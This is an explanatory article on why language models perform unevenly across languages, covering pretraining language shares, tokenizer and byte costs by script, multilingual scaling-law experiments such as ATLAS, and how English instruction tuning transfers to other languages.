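Few developers publish how much of their training text is in each language. *MEXA* (2024), a study of English-centric models, gives an English share of more than 92% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and 89.70% for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The nine largest languages on the web after English, including Russian, German and Spanish, together made up just over 1% of Llama 2's text. In 2024, Meta reported that about 8% of Llama 3's tokens were multilingual. Apertus, a model from Swiss developers, is unusual because about 40% of its pretraining data is in languages other than English.

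The web is much less English than the training data of most of these models. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) sampled 100,000 documents from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and identified 43.0% as English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives a figure of 49.5% of websites for August 2026, but it counts a site with one page the same as a site with a million. Even 43% may be too high for the web as a whole, since Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content". When a model's training data is 90% English, that share therefore reflects how its developer selected the data as well as what is on the web.

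### Estimating an undisclosed mix

Takase and Honda estimated the same figures for models whose developers keep them private. A pretrained model with no prompt tends to write text that resembles its training data, so they gave each model only the marker that opens a document, let it write 1,000 tokens, and repeated this 100,000 times. They then used software to identify the language of each text and took the resulting shares as their estimates. All figures in the table are percentages. The Llama 2 figures come from Meta, and the one in the last column includes text in no identified language.

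| | English | Chinese | Japanese | Russian | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 38.9 |
| Llama 2 | 89.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4 | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 19.6 |
| Sarashina2.2 | 73.7 | 2.0 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| LLM-jp-3 | 63.4 | 0.1 | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

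Even the Japanese models Sarashina2.2 and LLM-jp-3 appear to have learned mostly from English. Russian is the second-largest language in the archive, yet its share is not much above 1% for any model here.

Takase and Honda checked the method by applying it to Llama 2 and comparing the result with Meta's figures. Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of language pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.77 for the 7B model and 0.80 for the 13B model, so roughly nine pairs in ten were in the right order. This supports the ranking of languages but not the percentages, because a model could produce far too much English and still produce the other languages in the right order of frequency. As a rough check on the percentages, 7.7% of the texts Llama 3.1 generated were in languages other than English, close to Meta's figure of 8% for Llama 3. That check covers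 only one model, and the software also has to assign a language to program code, which probably inflates the English share for every model.

Percentages also don't show how much the totals have grown. Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023), so its 0.1% of Japanese was about 2 billion tokens. Takase and Honda estimate that Llama 3.1 trained on 274 billion Japanese tokens, over a hundred times as many, even though English made up a slightly larger share of its text. An English-dominant model can therefore still have trained on a great deal of text in another language.

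### From characters to tokens

A token holds more text in some languages than in others, so the same token count can represent different amounts of text. The difference begins with how computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Nearly all web text uses an encoding called UTF-8. As *MYTE* (2024) explains, UTF-8 uses one byte for a plain Latin letter, two for a letter in alphabets such as Cyrillic, and three or four for a character in Chinese and most Indian scripts. Arabic letters take two. In the usual hexadecimal notation, the T of "Tokyo" is the byte 54, the Arabic ط is D8 B7 and the Hindi ट is E0 A4 9F. Hindi also writes most vowels as separate three-byte signs, so टो takes six bytes, compared with two for "To".

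A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, then groups the bytes. Most developers build one with byte-pair encoding, which they run on a sample of text before pretraining starts:

1. Start with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte.
2. Find the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often in the sample.
3. Add the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the vocabulary is full.

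In an English-heavy sample, "t" and "h" merge early, and "the" soon becomes a single token. Hindi needs more merges, because the bytes E0 and A4, which begin many Hindi letters, have to merge with each other and then with a third byte to form a single letter. If the sample contains little Hindi, the vocabulary fills up before the merges produce common Hindi words.

The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) follows one sentence through several tokenizers:

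*I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please.*

أريد أن أشتري تذكرة قطار إلى طوكيو لو سمحت.

A Hindi version is:

मैं टोक्यो के लिए ट्रेन का टिकट खरीदना चाहता हूँ, कृपया।

| | English | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, counting vowel signs separately | 52 | 43 | 56 |
| Bytes in UTF-8 | 52 | 77 | 146 |
| Tokens, GPT-4 | 13 | 34 | about 62 |
| Tokens, GPT-5 | 13 | 19 | about 20 |

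The Hindi token counts in the table are estimates, made by multiplying the 13 English tokens by ratios from *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026). The paper compared 2,009 English sentences with professional translations and found that Hindi needs 4.78 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4's tokenizer, and 1.57 times as many on the newer tokenizer that GPT-4o and GPT-5 share.

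GPT-4's tokenizer splits the Hindi sentence into more tokens than it has characters, so the model processes it roughly letter by letter. The newer tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary (200,019 tokens instead of 100,277) and brings the token counts for both languages much closer to the English count. Not every recent model has improved in this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still uses 32 tokens for the Arabic sentence.

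Text in a non-Latin script can still take few tokens. The university's Chinese version, which leaves out "please", takes 12 tokens on GPT-5 and only 39 bytes, because each character carries so much meaning. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, but *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that it averages 2.26 tokens per word on the same tokenizer, compared with 1.22 for English.

### What an equal budget buys

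Suppose a developer wants to treat languages equally and trains on a billion tokens of each. To see how much content each language gets, Arimbur and colleagues use the ratio

$$P_L=\frac{\text{tokens for a text in language } L}{\text{tokens for the same text in English}} .$$

If a text in language $L$ takes $P_L$ times as many tokens as the same text in English, then $B$ tokens of $L$ hold as much content as $B/P_L$ tokens of English. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a billion tokens of Hindi hold as much as about 640 million tokens of English. The equivalent is 200 million for Odia, which has a ratio of 5.01, and 73 million for Santali in its own Ol Chiki script, which has a ratio of 13.72. Training on a billion tokens involves the same number of predictions in each language, but the Santali text contains far fewer facts and sentences. The ratio also affects users, because providers charge by the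 token and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once.

The same comparison in bytes is called the byte premium. Researchers often report dataset sizes in gigabytes, so Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024) computed the premium for 1,155 languages in *A Bit of a Problem*. For the train-ticket sentence, it is about 1.5 in Arabic and 2.8 in Hindi. A gigabyte of Hindi text therefore holds much less content than a gigabyte of English, whatever tokenizer the model uses.

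Developers can't change the byte premium without abandoning UTF-8, but they largely control the token ratio. Kashmiri, which is written in two scripts, is an example. The tokenizer of Sarvam-1, a model made for Indian languages, uses 1.74 times as many tokens for Kashmiri as for English in the Devanagari script, which Hindi also uses, and 7.25 times as many in the Arabic script. With the same company's later Sarvam-30B tokenizer, the ratio falls to 2.33 for the Arabic script and rises slightly to 1.93 for Devanagari. That tokenizer uses only 1.43 times as many tokens for Odia as for English.

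Tokenizers have improved quickly for widely used languages. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) found that a Hindi token averaged 1.7 bytes, less than one letter, with GPT-2's tokenizer and 9.3 bytes, about three letters, with Gemma 3's. English bytes per token rose by less than 10% over the same period. GPT-2's tokenizer did poorly on Hindi partly because of a rule it applied before any merging. The rule did not count Indian vowel signs as letters and split words at each one, so words with these signs could not become single tokens, however much Hindi the tokenizer's training sample contained.

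The remaining differences are harder to remove because all the languages share a limited number of places in the vocabulary. In *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026), Arimbur and colleagues built a vocabulary the same size as GPT-4o's that needed fewer tokens for the same text in 160 of 204 languages. They then tripled the sample text for the other 44. The new vocabulary needed fewer tokens than GPT-4o's in 33 of those, but no longer did so in 8 others, including Greek, Korean and Polish. English and the Indian languages also needed slightly more tokens than before. Only a larger vocabulary, of 524,288 tokens, improved on GPT-4o's in every language except German.

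Using fewer tokens does not necessarily make a model better. These measurements cover cost and compression, and the researchers did not train a language model with their new vocabularies to test whether its answers improved.

### Predicting scores from data and distance

If the amount of text drives the language gap, models should score higher in languages with more text. Guo and Sasano (2026), in *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?*, tested this on six open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. They studied the 37 languages that each make up more than 0.1% of Common Crawl and measured the text available in each by the logarithm of its page count. They also used a database of linguistic features to measure each language's distance from English in four respects, including grammar and sound. The models answered reading-comprehension questions and exam questions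 from MMLU-ProX, and translated English sentences into each language and back.

The amount of training text correlated with higher scores in all 18 combinations of model and task, but the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.82. Distance in syntax correlated with lower scores in every combination, with values from −0.41 to −0.78. Other kinds of distance mattered less. Both measures are useful for a language like Korean, which Qwen3-8B translates worse than the amount of Korean text would suggest and whose syntax is very unlike that of English.

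Guo and Sasano combined the two measures into one score,

$$f_\alpha(L)=10\,\alpha\,(1-\mathrm{Syn}(L))+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Res}(L),$$

where $\mathrm{Syn}$ is syntactic distance from English, $\mathrm{Res}$ is the logarithm of the page count and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. This correlated with performance at 0.60 to 0.87. However, they picked the best $\alpha$ for each model and task on the same data they were trying to explain. Since $\alpha$ can be 0 or 1, the combination could hardly do worse than the better of the two measures. In several cases, such as Gemma's reading comprehension, the improvement was tiny, so the combined figures are weak evidence that the measures complement each other.

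Takase and Honda compared how different models perform in a single language, Japanese. Scores on mathematics and general exam questions in Japanese rose with a model's total training compute, regardless of the language of the training text. Scores on Japanese culture rose with the compute used for training on Japanese text. Each relationship explains slightly more than half of the variation between models. For example, the small Sarashina2.2-3B scores 52.0% on a set of Japanese encyclopaedic questions, compared with 26.8% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but the Qwen model leads by 76.0% to 60.4% on Japanese mathematics problems. The amount of training text in a language may therefore matter a lot for local knowledge and much less for skills that a model can learn in English.

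Tokenization predicts scores as well. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) calculated how many words in each of 15 languages are encoded as a single token and found that languages with more of these words score higher on MMLU-ProX. In the Qwen2.5 family, where every size uses the same tokenizer, those languages also gained more from larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But a language gets single-token words because it is common in the tokenizer's sample, and such languages usually have a lot of pretraining text too. Chiu acknowledges this overlap and makes no causal claim.

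In all of these studies, the possible causes are correlated. A language with plenty of web text is likely to be European, use the Latin alphabet, have syntax somewhat like that of English and break into few tokens. It also has more experienced translators, so if translated tests such as MMLU-ProX contain more errors in languages unlike English, those errors will account for part of the apparent effect of syntactic distance. With only 37 languages, no statistical adjustment can reliably separate so many causes. Page counts are also a poor proxy for training data. Russian, for example, makes up 9.8% of the archive but an estimated 0.6% of Qwen 3's text.

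The amount of text available in a language does not fully explain how well a model performs in it. On grade-school mathematics problems translated from English, Gemma 3-27B scores 84.4% in Swahili and 75.6% in Japanese, although the web has far more Japanese text than Swahili. Word order does not explain the gap either, since Telugu and Bengali put the verb last, as Japanese does, and score 82.8% and 84.8%. Errors in the Japanese translation may lower the score. Writing out the reasoning in Japanese also seems to lower it, because the score rises to 81.2% when the worked examples in the prompt use English reasoning.

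### Whether some languages are harder to model

Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* and argue that models perform unequally across languages because of design choices. Tokenizers split text in some languages badly, the same training budget covers less content in some languages than in others, and unrelated languages interfere with each other when they share a model's parameters. The review concludes that the gap rarely arises because a language's rich grammar or distance from English makes it harder to model. Children everywhere learn the language around them, though the order in which they master particular constructions varies.

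The best evidence that grammar makes some languages harder to model comes from morphology, the way languages build words. Turkish *evlerimde* means "in my houses" and consists of *ev* (house), *-ler* (plural), *-im* (my) and *-de* (in). If a tokenizer cuts the word at those points, a model can reuse the pieces in thousands of other words, but if it produces *evl*, *eri* and *mde*, the model has to learn each form almost separately. In 2018, Cotterell and colleagues compared 21 languages and found that models were worse at predicting text in those with richer morphology. When they replaced every word with its dictionary form, most of the effect disappeared. Later researchers narrowed the gap without changing the grammar, either by cutting words at meaningful points or by adjusting the amount of training text for the byte premium, the extra bytes some languages need to express the same content.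 Their results are hard to explain if the grammar itself is the obstacle.

Shani and colleagues call the evidence on word order and syntax mixed. They report that basic word order does not reliably predict how well a model predicts text, and that syntax explains less than tokenization does. Guo and Sasano, however, found syntactic distance to be among the best predictors of scores. These findings are compatible because a language can be far from English without being harder to model in itself. A model trained mostly on English can transfer more of what it learned to Norwegian than to Korean, and one trained mostly on Korean would presumably have more trouble with English. In *Could We Have Had Better Multilingual LLMs*, Diandaru, Susanto and colleagues pursued this idea by asking whether Llama 2 would have translated better with a different central language.

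Still, the survey's conclusion is stronger for some measures than for others. Much of its evidence concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and Shani and colleagues point out that a model can predict a language well and still perform unreliably in it. They also report that gaps shrink under fairer conditions, which leaves open how much would remain if segmentation, encoding and exposure were all equal. Nobody has run that comparison on a model of commercial size. Current tokenizers are also far from the recommended design. When Arimbur and colleagues tested nine of them on Hindi and Marathi, at most 35% of the cuts inside words fell between meaningful parts.

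Comparing Hindi and Sanskrit suggests that token counts explain only part of the problem. GPT-5's gap on IndicIFEval is far larger in Sanskrit than in Hindi, although the two languages share a script and GPT-5's tokenizer needs only about a third more tokens for the same content in Sanskrit. Sanskrit has much less modern text and much richer morphology, but this comparison doesn't show which matters more.

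The scarcity of text also doesn't fit neatly under either language difficulty or poor design. A developer can give Swahili a better tokenizer and a larger share of the training data, but the three large web collections mentioned earlier contain only about 2.9 billion Swahili tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 14 trillion English tokens, if the estimated share is right. To give Swahili equal exposure, Meta would have had to repeat the Swahili text thousands of times or discard nearly all of the English.

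## Pretraining experiments that vary the mix of languages

Researchers can separate the effect of missing text from other causes of the language gap by training many models from scratch and changing only the mix of languages. Comparing released models can't do this, because the possible causes overlap. The largest such public study is *ATLAS* (2025), by Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, which covers 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The training text came from MADLAD-400, a web collection in more than 400 languages, with 2.8 trillion tokens of English and 770 million of Swahili.

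Longpre and colleagues measured each model's loss in up to 48 languages. Pretraining lowers loss by making a model better at predicting text. The researchers used a version of loss that can be compared across languages even when the tokenizer splits their text differently.

### How much text a language effectively has

ATLAS predicts the loss in a target language $t$ from the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of "effective data":

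$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}} .$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its effective data grow, at rates that the researchers estimate from the runs. Effective data has three parts:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_{i} \tau_i\, S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\, S(D_{\text{other}}).$$

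For Swahili, $D_t$ is the Swahili text, which counts in full. The middle part of the formula covers a few other languages, each with its own weight $\tau_i$. If $\tau_i$ were 0.2, five tokens of that language would count as much as one token of Swahili. The formula worked best when these languages were the three that appeared most often alongside the target language in the training mixes, though ideally they would be the ones most useful to the target language. All remaining text shares a single weight.

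The function $S$ discounts repetition. If a language has $U$ unique tokens and the model trains on $D$ tokens of it in total, then

$$S(D) = \begin{cases} D & \text{if } D \le U,\\[4pt] U\left[1+\dfrac{1-e^{-\lambda(D/U-1)}}{\lambda}\right] & \text{if } D > U. \end{cases}$$

If a model sees a language's 10 billion unique tokens four times, and the decay parameter $\lambda$ is 1 (an invented value), the 40 billion training tokens count as $10\,(1+1-e^{-3})$, or about 19.5 billion. Further passes add almost nothing, because the total can never exceed 20 billion. At the same $\lambda$, the 2.9 billion Swahili tokens in the three web collections mentioned earlier would never count as more than 5.8 billion, so repeating them thousands of times to match English would be pointless. A smaller $\lambda$ discounts repetition less. At 0.1, the four passes count as about 36 billion tokens.

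Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple (2026) studied repeated data in over 2,000 training runs for *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. They mixed a limited amount of German with as much fresh English as training required, and ran smaller checks with French and Swahili. Earlier research had found that when an entire dataset is repeated, returns drop noticeably after about four passes. With fresh English in the mix, the best number of passes over the German was 15–20 in long training runs. They discounted repeated text with the same function as ATLAS, written with $1/\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$. That function levels off but never declines, whereas in the actual runs too much repetition eventually made the German loss worse. Larger models reached this point sooner but still achieved a lower loss before it. The largest model had only 805 million parameters, so the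 15–20 figure may not hold for commercial models.

With target-language text alone, the ATLAS formula explains 70% of the variation in loss across held-out multilingual runs. Adding terms for text in other languages raises this to 98%. For mixes unlike any used to fit the formula, the separate weights for three languages raise the explained variation from 66% to 82%. How well a model predicts Swahili therefore also depends on the rest of its training text.

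### Which languages help each other

To measure how much one language helps another, Longpre and colleagues compared a model trained on a single language with a model of the same size that trained half on that language and half on a second one. The bilingual transfer score is

$$\text{BTS}_{s\to t} = \frac{2\,d_{\text{mono}}-d_{\text{bi}}}{d_{\text{mono}}},$$

where $d_{\text{mono}}$ is 42 billion tokens of the target language $t$, and $d_{\text{bi}}$ is the total number of tokens that the bilingual model needs to reach the same loss in $t$. Suppose the target is Portuguese and the other language is Spanish. After 84 billion tokens, the bilingual model has seen 42 billion of Portuguese. If it matches the Portuguese-only model at that point, Spanish has neither helped nor hurt, and the score is 0. If it gets there after 75.6 billion tokens, the score is 0.2. If it takes 100.8 billion, the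 score is −0.4.

English is among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages, ahead of French (16), Spanish (13) and Hebrew (11). In a shorter article also titled *ATLAS*, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) suggest that English, French and Spanish are widely useful because the web has a lot of good, varied text in them.

Sharing a script makes the largest difference. Language pairs with the same script have a mean score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Both means are negative, so the typical partner slows the model down even when the scripts match. Under the formula, a score of −0.23 means that the bilingual model needs about 47 billion tokens of the target language to match what the other model learned from 42 billion, and a score of −0.39 means it needs about 50 billion. So one of a language's "best partners" may only be one that does little harm. Interference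 also shrinks in larger models.

Transfer between distant languages is often unequal. French and Spanish help each other about equally, as do Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Persian do not, nor do Russian and Vietnamese. Across all pairs, the correlation between the scores in the two directions is −0.11, so the score in one direction is practically useless for predicting the score in the other.

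Longpre and colleagues measured only 90 of this map's 1,444 scores directly, by training bilingual models for every pairing of ten languages. They estimated the rest by training a multilingual model further on one language at a time and recording how its loss changed in the others. The estimates fit the measured scores well ($R^2$ = 0.85), but that check covers only languages with plenty of text by world standards, of which Hindi has the least. The finding that Urdu and Pashto interfere with every other language is an extrapolation, and so is Hebrew's high rank.

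*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) found that similar grammar mattered more than shared vocabulary. The team trained over 10,000 very small models, most of them on a target language plus ten others. For target languages with little text, the syntactic similarity of the added languages explained 24.2% of the variation in results. Including vocabulary overlap and geographic distance raised this only to 26.4%. The tokenizers may account for some of the disagreement with ATLAS. In ATLAS, Longpre and colleagues used one vocabulary for both languages in a bilingual model, which lets languages in the same script share many tokens, while Chang and colleagues used a separate tokenizer for each target language.

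Language family is a less reliable guide. He, Benhaim and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, proposed that the loss for a family depends only on that family's share of the training text, whatever makes up the rest. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, found a counterexample. They trained two models on 100 billion tokens each, half of them Chinese. The rest of the first model's text was nearly all Spanish, with 0.5% Japanese, and they swapped those two shares for the second. Chinese, Japanese and Spanish belong to three different families, so the proposed law predicts the same Chinese loss for both models. The model with more Japanese had a much lower Chinese loss, probably because written Japanese shares much of its vocabulary with Chinese.

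English can also substitute for a related language in the training mix. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on a group of mainly Slavic languages together with English, Russian or both. English helped the group about as much as Russian did, as long as English made up no more than half of the text. Above that share, when little text in the other languages was left, Russian helped slightly more. Combining English and Russian worked best.

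### The curse of multilinguality

All the languages in a model normally share its parameters. A parameter change that improves predictions in Thai may worsen them in Finnish, and with enough languages, the model may perform worse in each one than a model trained on that language alone. Conneau and colleagues described this effect, now known as the curse of multilinguality, in 2020. They found that in a model of fixed size, adding languages at first helps those with little text, but beyond some point performance declines in all languages.

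Chang and colleagues expressed both effects as equivalent amounts of text. For a language with 1 million tokens, adding text in ten similar languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in that language. For a language with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion tokens in ten other languages hurt the largest models as much as deleting 63% of the language's text, and the smallest as much as deleting 88%. But the largest models had only about 45 million parameters. Llama 3.1-8B is almost 180 times that size, and the harm shrank as model size increased, even across the narrow range they tested.

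Longpre and colleagues tested larger models with 4 to 50 languages in equal amounts. To describe the results, they added the number of languages $K$ to the formula for loss:

$$L = E + A\,N^{-\alpha}K^{\phi} + B\,D_t^{-\beta}K^{\psi} .$$

They estimate $\phi$ at 0.11. Because it is positive, adding languages raises the loss as if the model had become smaller. Their estimate for $\psi$ is −0.04, so other languages also make each token of the target language slightly more valuable. If a developer wants to go from $K$ to $rK$ languages without raising the loss in any of them, the cheapest way is to hold each of the last two terms constant, which gives

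$$\frac{N'}{N}=r^{\phi/\alpha}, \qquad \frac{D'_{\text{tot}}}{D_{\text{tot}}}=r^{\,1+\psi/\beta}.$$

The two exponents come to about 0.24 and 0.73.

| Number of languages | Model size | Total text | Text per language | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.18 | × 1.66 | × 0.83 | × 1.96 |
| × 4 | × 1.4 | × 2.74 | × 0.68 | × 3.8 |

Longpre and Ebrahimi call this a mild tax on capacity. Covering more languages requires a larger model, but each language needs less text, so training compute per language falls slightly. Covering four times as many languages takes 3.8 times the compute, compared with four times for training four separate models that each cover a quarter of the languages. The larger model also takes more compute to run after training. English loses the most from sharing a model, since it gains less from other languages than they gain from it.

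The rule assumes that every language can supply an equal share of fresh text, but Swahili has too little for that, and Santali has even less. ATLAS discounts repeated text, but the rule for adding languages leaves that discount out, so a developer can't apply it directly to fifty languages of very unequal size. For a language with little text, further training of an existing multilingual model usually works better than training from scratch. In models with 2 billion parameters, training from scratch on one language matched further training only after 144 to 283 billion tokens.

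### Too many languages or too little good text

When the total amount of text is fixed, adding a language leaves less text for the others, and the resulting harm can be mistaken for a shortage of model capacity. Foroutan and colleagues separated the two effects by training models on 30 languages. One set of runs fixed the total at 100 billion tokens and varied the English share from 0 to 100%. Loss in the other languages held steady until English reached about 40%, then rose. The other set kept 90 billion tokens of non-English text and added English on top. The other languages were largely unaffected, even when English made up 60% of the mix. At this scale, English text hurts performance in other languages mainly when it replaces text in those languages.

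They then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages, always with 40 billion tokens of English out of 100 billion. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. This may be only weak evidence against the curse, because the rarer languages contribute very little text in those proportions and may have taken up little of the model's capacity.

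A harder test uses temperature sampling, a common way to increase the share of rare languages. A language with share $q$ of the available text gets a new share proportional to $q^{1/\tau}$. With $\tau = 3.3$, a language with 1,000 times as much text as another gets only about 8 times the share. In these runs, English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707 as the number of languages went from 25 to 400, and loss in the other languages rose by up to about 0.1. When the researchers held the text in the existing languages constant, the increase was smaller but did not disappear. They attribute the damage to noisy text in the rarest languages, which they call a "curse of data quality". This is plausible, but they did not vary quality separately from quantity.

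*ÜberWeb* (2026), a study by the data-curation company DatologyAI, did vary data quality. Its researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters, each on equal parts English and one of 13 other languages. Their curation filters web text and adds passages that a model has rephrased. Curating only the English half improved scores in 12 of the 13 other languages, by an average of 3.9% relative to the baseline. Curating both halves raised the average improvement to 16.9%. The company concludes that the curse of multilinguality comes from correctable flaws in the data, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Every model in this experiment was trained on two languages, so the comparison can't show what happens as the number grows.

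DatologyAI also machine-translated English pages into Hindi, Bengali and Arabic and added them to the text in each language. Randomly chosen pages made little difference, while pages selected for quality improved scores by 5.1%. The benchmarks were also translated, so the real benefit may be smaller.

*Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (2024) reports no significant curse of multilinguality in models trained on one to four languages. This was an easy case. The languages were English, French, German and Spanish, and the text in the last three was translated from the English, so each added language brought new words but few new facts.

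Newer evidence suggests that capacity does matter. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) studies models that read text as images and so have no tokenizer that could split some languages badly. With data and compute per language held fixed, average performance in the four languages shared by all the multilingual models fell on all five benchmarks as more languages were added, so less text per language cannot explain the drop. A larger model more than made up the loss. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents text needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 10 languages to 100 would require no more extra space than going from 1 to 10. Trained models in the study still showed a curse, so training does not seem to use the space as efficiently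 as the proof shows is possible.

The papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. In ATLAS, going from 25 to 400 languages multiplies the capacity term by $16^{0.11}$, or about 1.36, and that term is already small in a model with billions of parameters. An effect this small would be easy to miss in the runs by Foroutan and colleagues. For most languages, a shortage of good text is probably a bigger problem than competition for parameters.

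### From prediction loss to assistants

Loss is an imperfect predictor of even ordinary test scores. Foroutan and colleagues' 25-language models had nearly the same English loss with natural proportions (2.678) as with temperature sampling (2.675), but their average benchmark scores were 50.1% and 43.2%, respectively. Conversely, when English took up more than half of a fixed budget, loss in the other languages rose but their benchmark scores did not fall.

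The conclusions are also limited by model size, since the largest model in ATLAS has 8 billion parameters, likely far fewer than the strongest commercial models. Interference weakened as models grew, so the commercial models probably lose less from each added language, but the experiments did not include models large enough to confirm this.

For alignment, the larger problem is that these experiments stop at pretraining. A model that has only learned to predict text hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, so its loss in Swahili can't show whether refusals learned from English examples would carry over. Better Swahili might help an assistant recognize harmful requests that a weaker one would miss, but it would also make any harmful instructions it gives easier to follow.

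## Instruction-tuning experiments that add languages

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gave an early sign that alignment training in English carries over to other languages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues made it by training GPT-3 on example answers and human preferences, with data that was over 96% English (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with three more story prompts, but InstructGPT wrote the story in French. The researchers took this as a hopeful sign that alignment could extend to requests that people had never supervised. However, they picked the prompt to illustrate the point and did not measure how often the model succeeded. They also noticed that InstructGPT often answered in English when the request was in another language.

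### What the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts

The superficial alignment hypothesis would explain the frog story. It holds that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches the format of an answer. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues inferred that a small set of tuning examples should be enough, and they used 1,000. Applied to languages, the hypothesis predicts that English examples will be enough for any language the model learned well in pretraining, except perhaps for teaching it to reply in the user's language. It also predicts that tuning can do little for a language that pretraining barely covered.

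These predictions are hard to test because "knowledge" and "format" have no agreed definitions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P): \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\},$$

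the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target with the model's help. The program can contain training examples, changed parameters or a prompt. In these terms, the hypothesis says that many tasks that would take a very long program from scratch take a short one once a pretrained model is available. As little as 151 kilobytes, the size of a single image, was enough for strong results on some tasks. But getting the best performance out of a model that had only been through pretraining typically took megabytes to gigabytes. How superficial alignment looks therefore depends on how good the answers have to be, and the same may be true of carrying it into another language.

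### How far English examples carry

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, tuned Llama 2 13B only on English examples, using either the 15,000 pairs in Dolly or the 1,000 from *LIMA*. They tested the models in English, French, Portuguese and Russian. Native or fluent speakers rated the answers to 30 prompts on a scale from 0 to 2. "Other" is the average for French, Portuguese and Russian.

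| | Dolly, English | Dolly, other | LIMA, English | LIMA, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language | 2.00 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 1.27 |
| Fluency | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.25 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 | 1.46 | 1.83 | 1.16 |
| Helpfulness | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.60 | 0.94 |

The Dolly model nearly always replied in the right language, even though Llama 2's pretraining text was overwhelmingly English. The *LIMA* examples worked almost as well in English, as the hypothesis predicts, but poorly in other languages. The model trained on them overfitted to English and often replied in English or wrote incoherent text. Training on the larger dataset with a learning rate ten times too high did similar damage. English-only tuning can therefore damage a model's other languages even when the model does well in English tests.

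Factual accuracy was the main weakness in the other languages. For example, the Dolly model explained the rules of popular American sports well in English but often made them up in French, Portuguese or Russian. Adding translations of Dolly into all three languages raised the score for replying in the right language to 1.96, but factual accuracy fell to 1.24 and helpfulness to 1.09. With only 30 prompts, the declines may be partly noise, but the extra examples clearly did not improve accuracy. Harmlessness was nearly perfect in every language, but most of the prompts were everyday requests such as writing an email, so they barely tested refusals.

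Evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis also came from a model with a much smaller share of English in its pretraining text. In *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*, Weber, Thellmann and colleagues (2024) tuned a 7B model whose pretraining text was about 42% English. They compared roughly 1,000 examples per language with 64,000 per language in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. The model needed the larger datasets to follow instructions well, which they present as a counterexample to the hypothesis. Tuning on parallel examples in several languages instead of one also improved instruction following across languages by up to 9.9%, but the full five-language mix had five times as many examples as a single-language set.

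### Replacing English examples

Researchers began testing multilingual training mixes soon after InstructGPT. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained models on many language tasks, such as summarization and question answering. Training on English tasks alone improved results in other languages. Training on a mix that was only 39% English improved results further, even on English tests, but that mix also included new kinds of tasks, such as translation and programming. The gain in English may have come from those tasks rather than the added languages.

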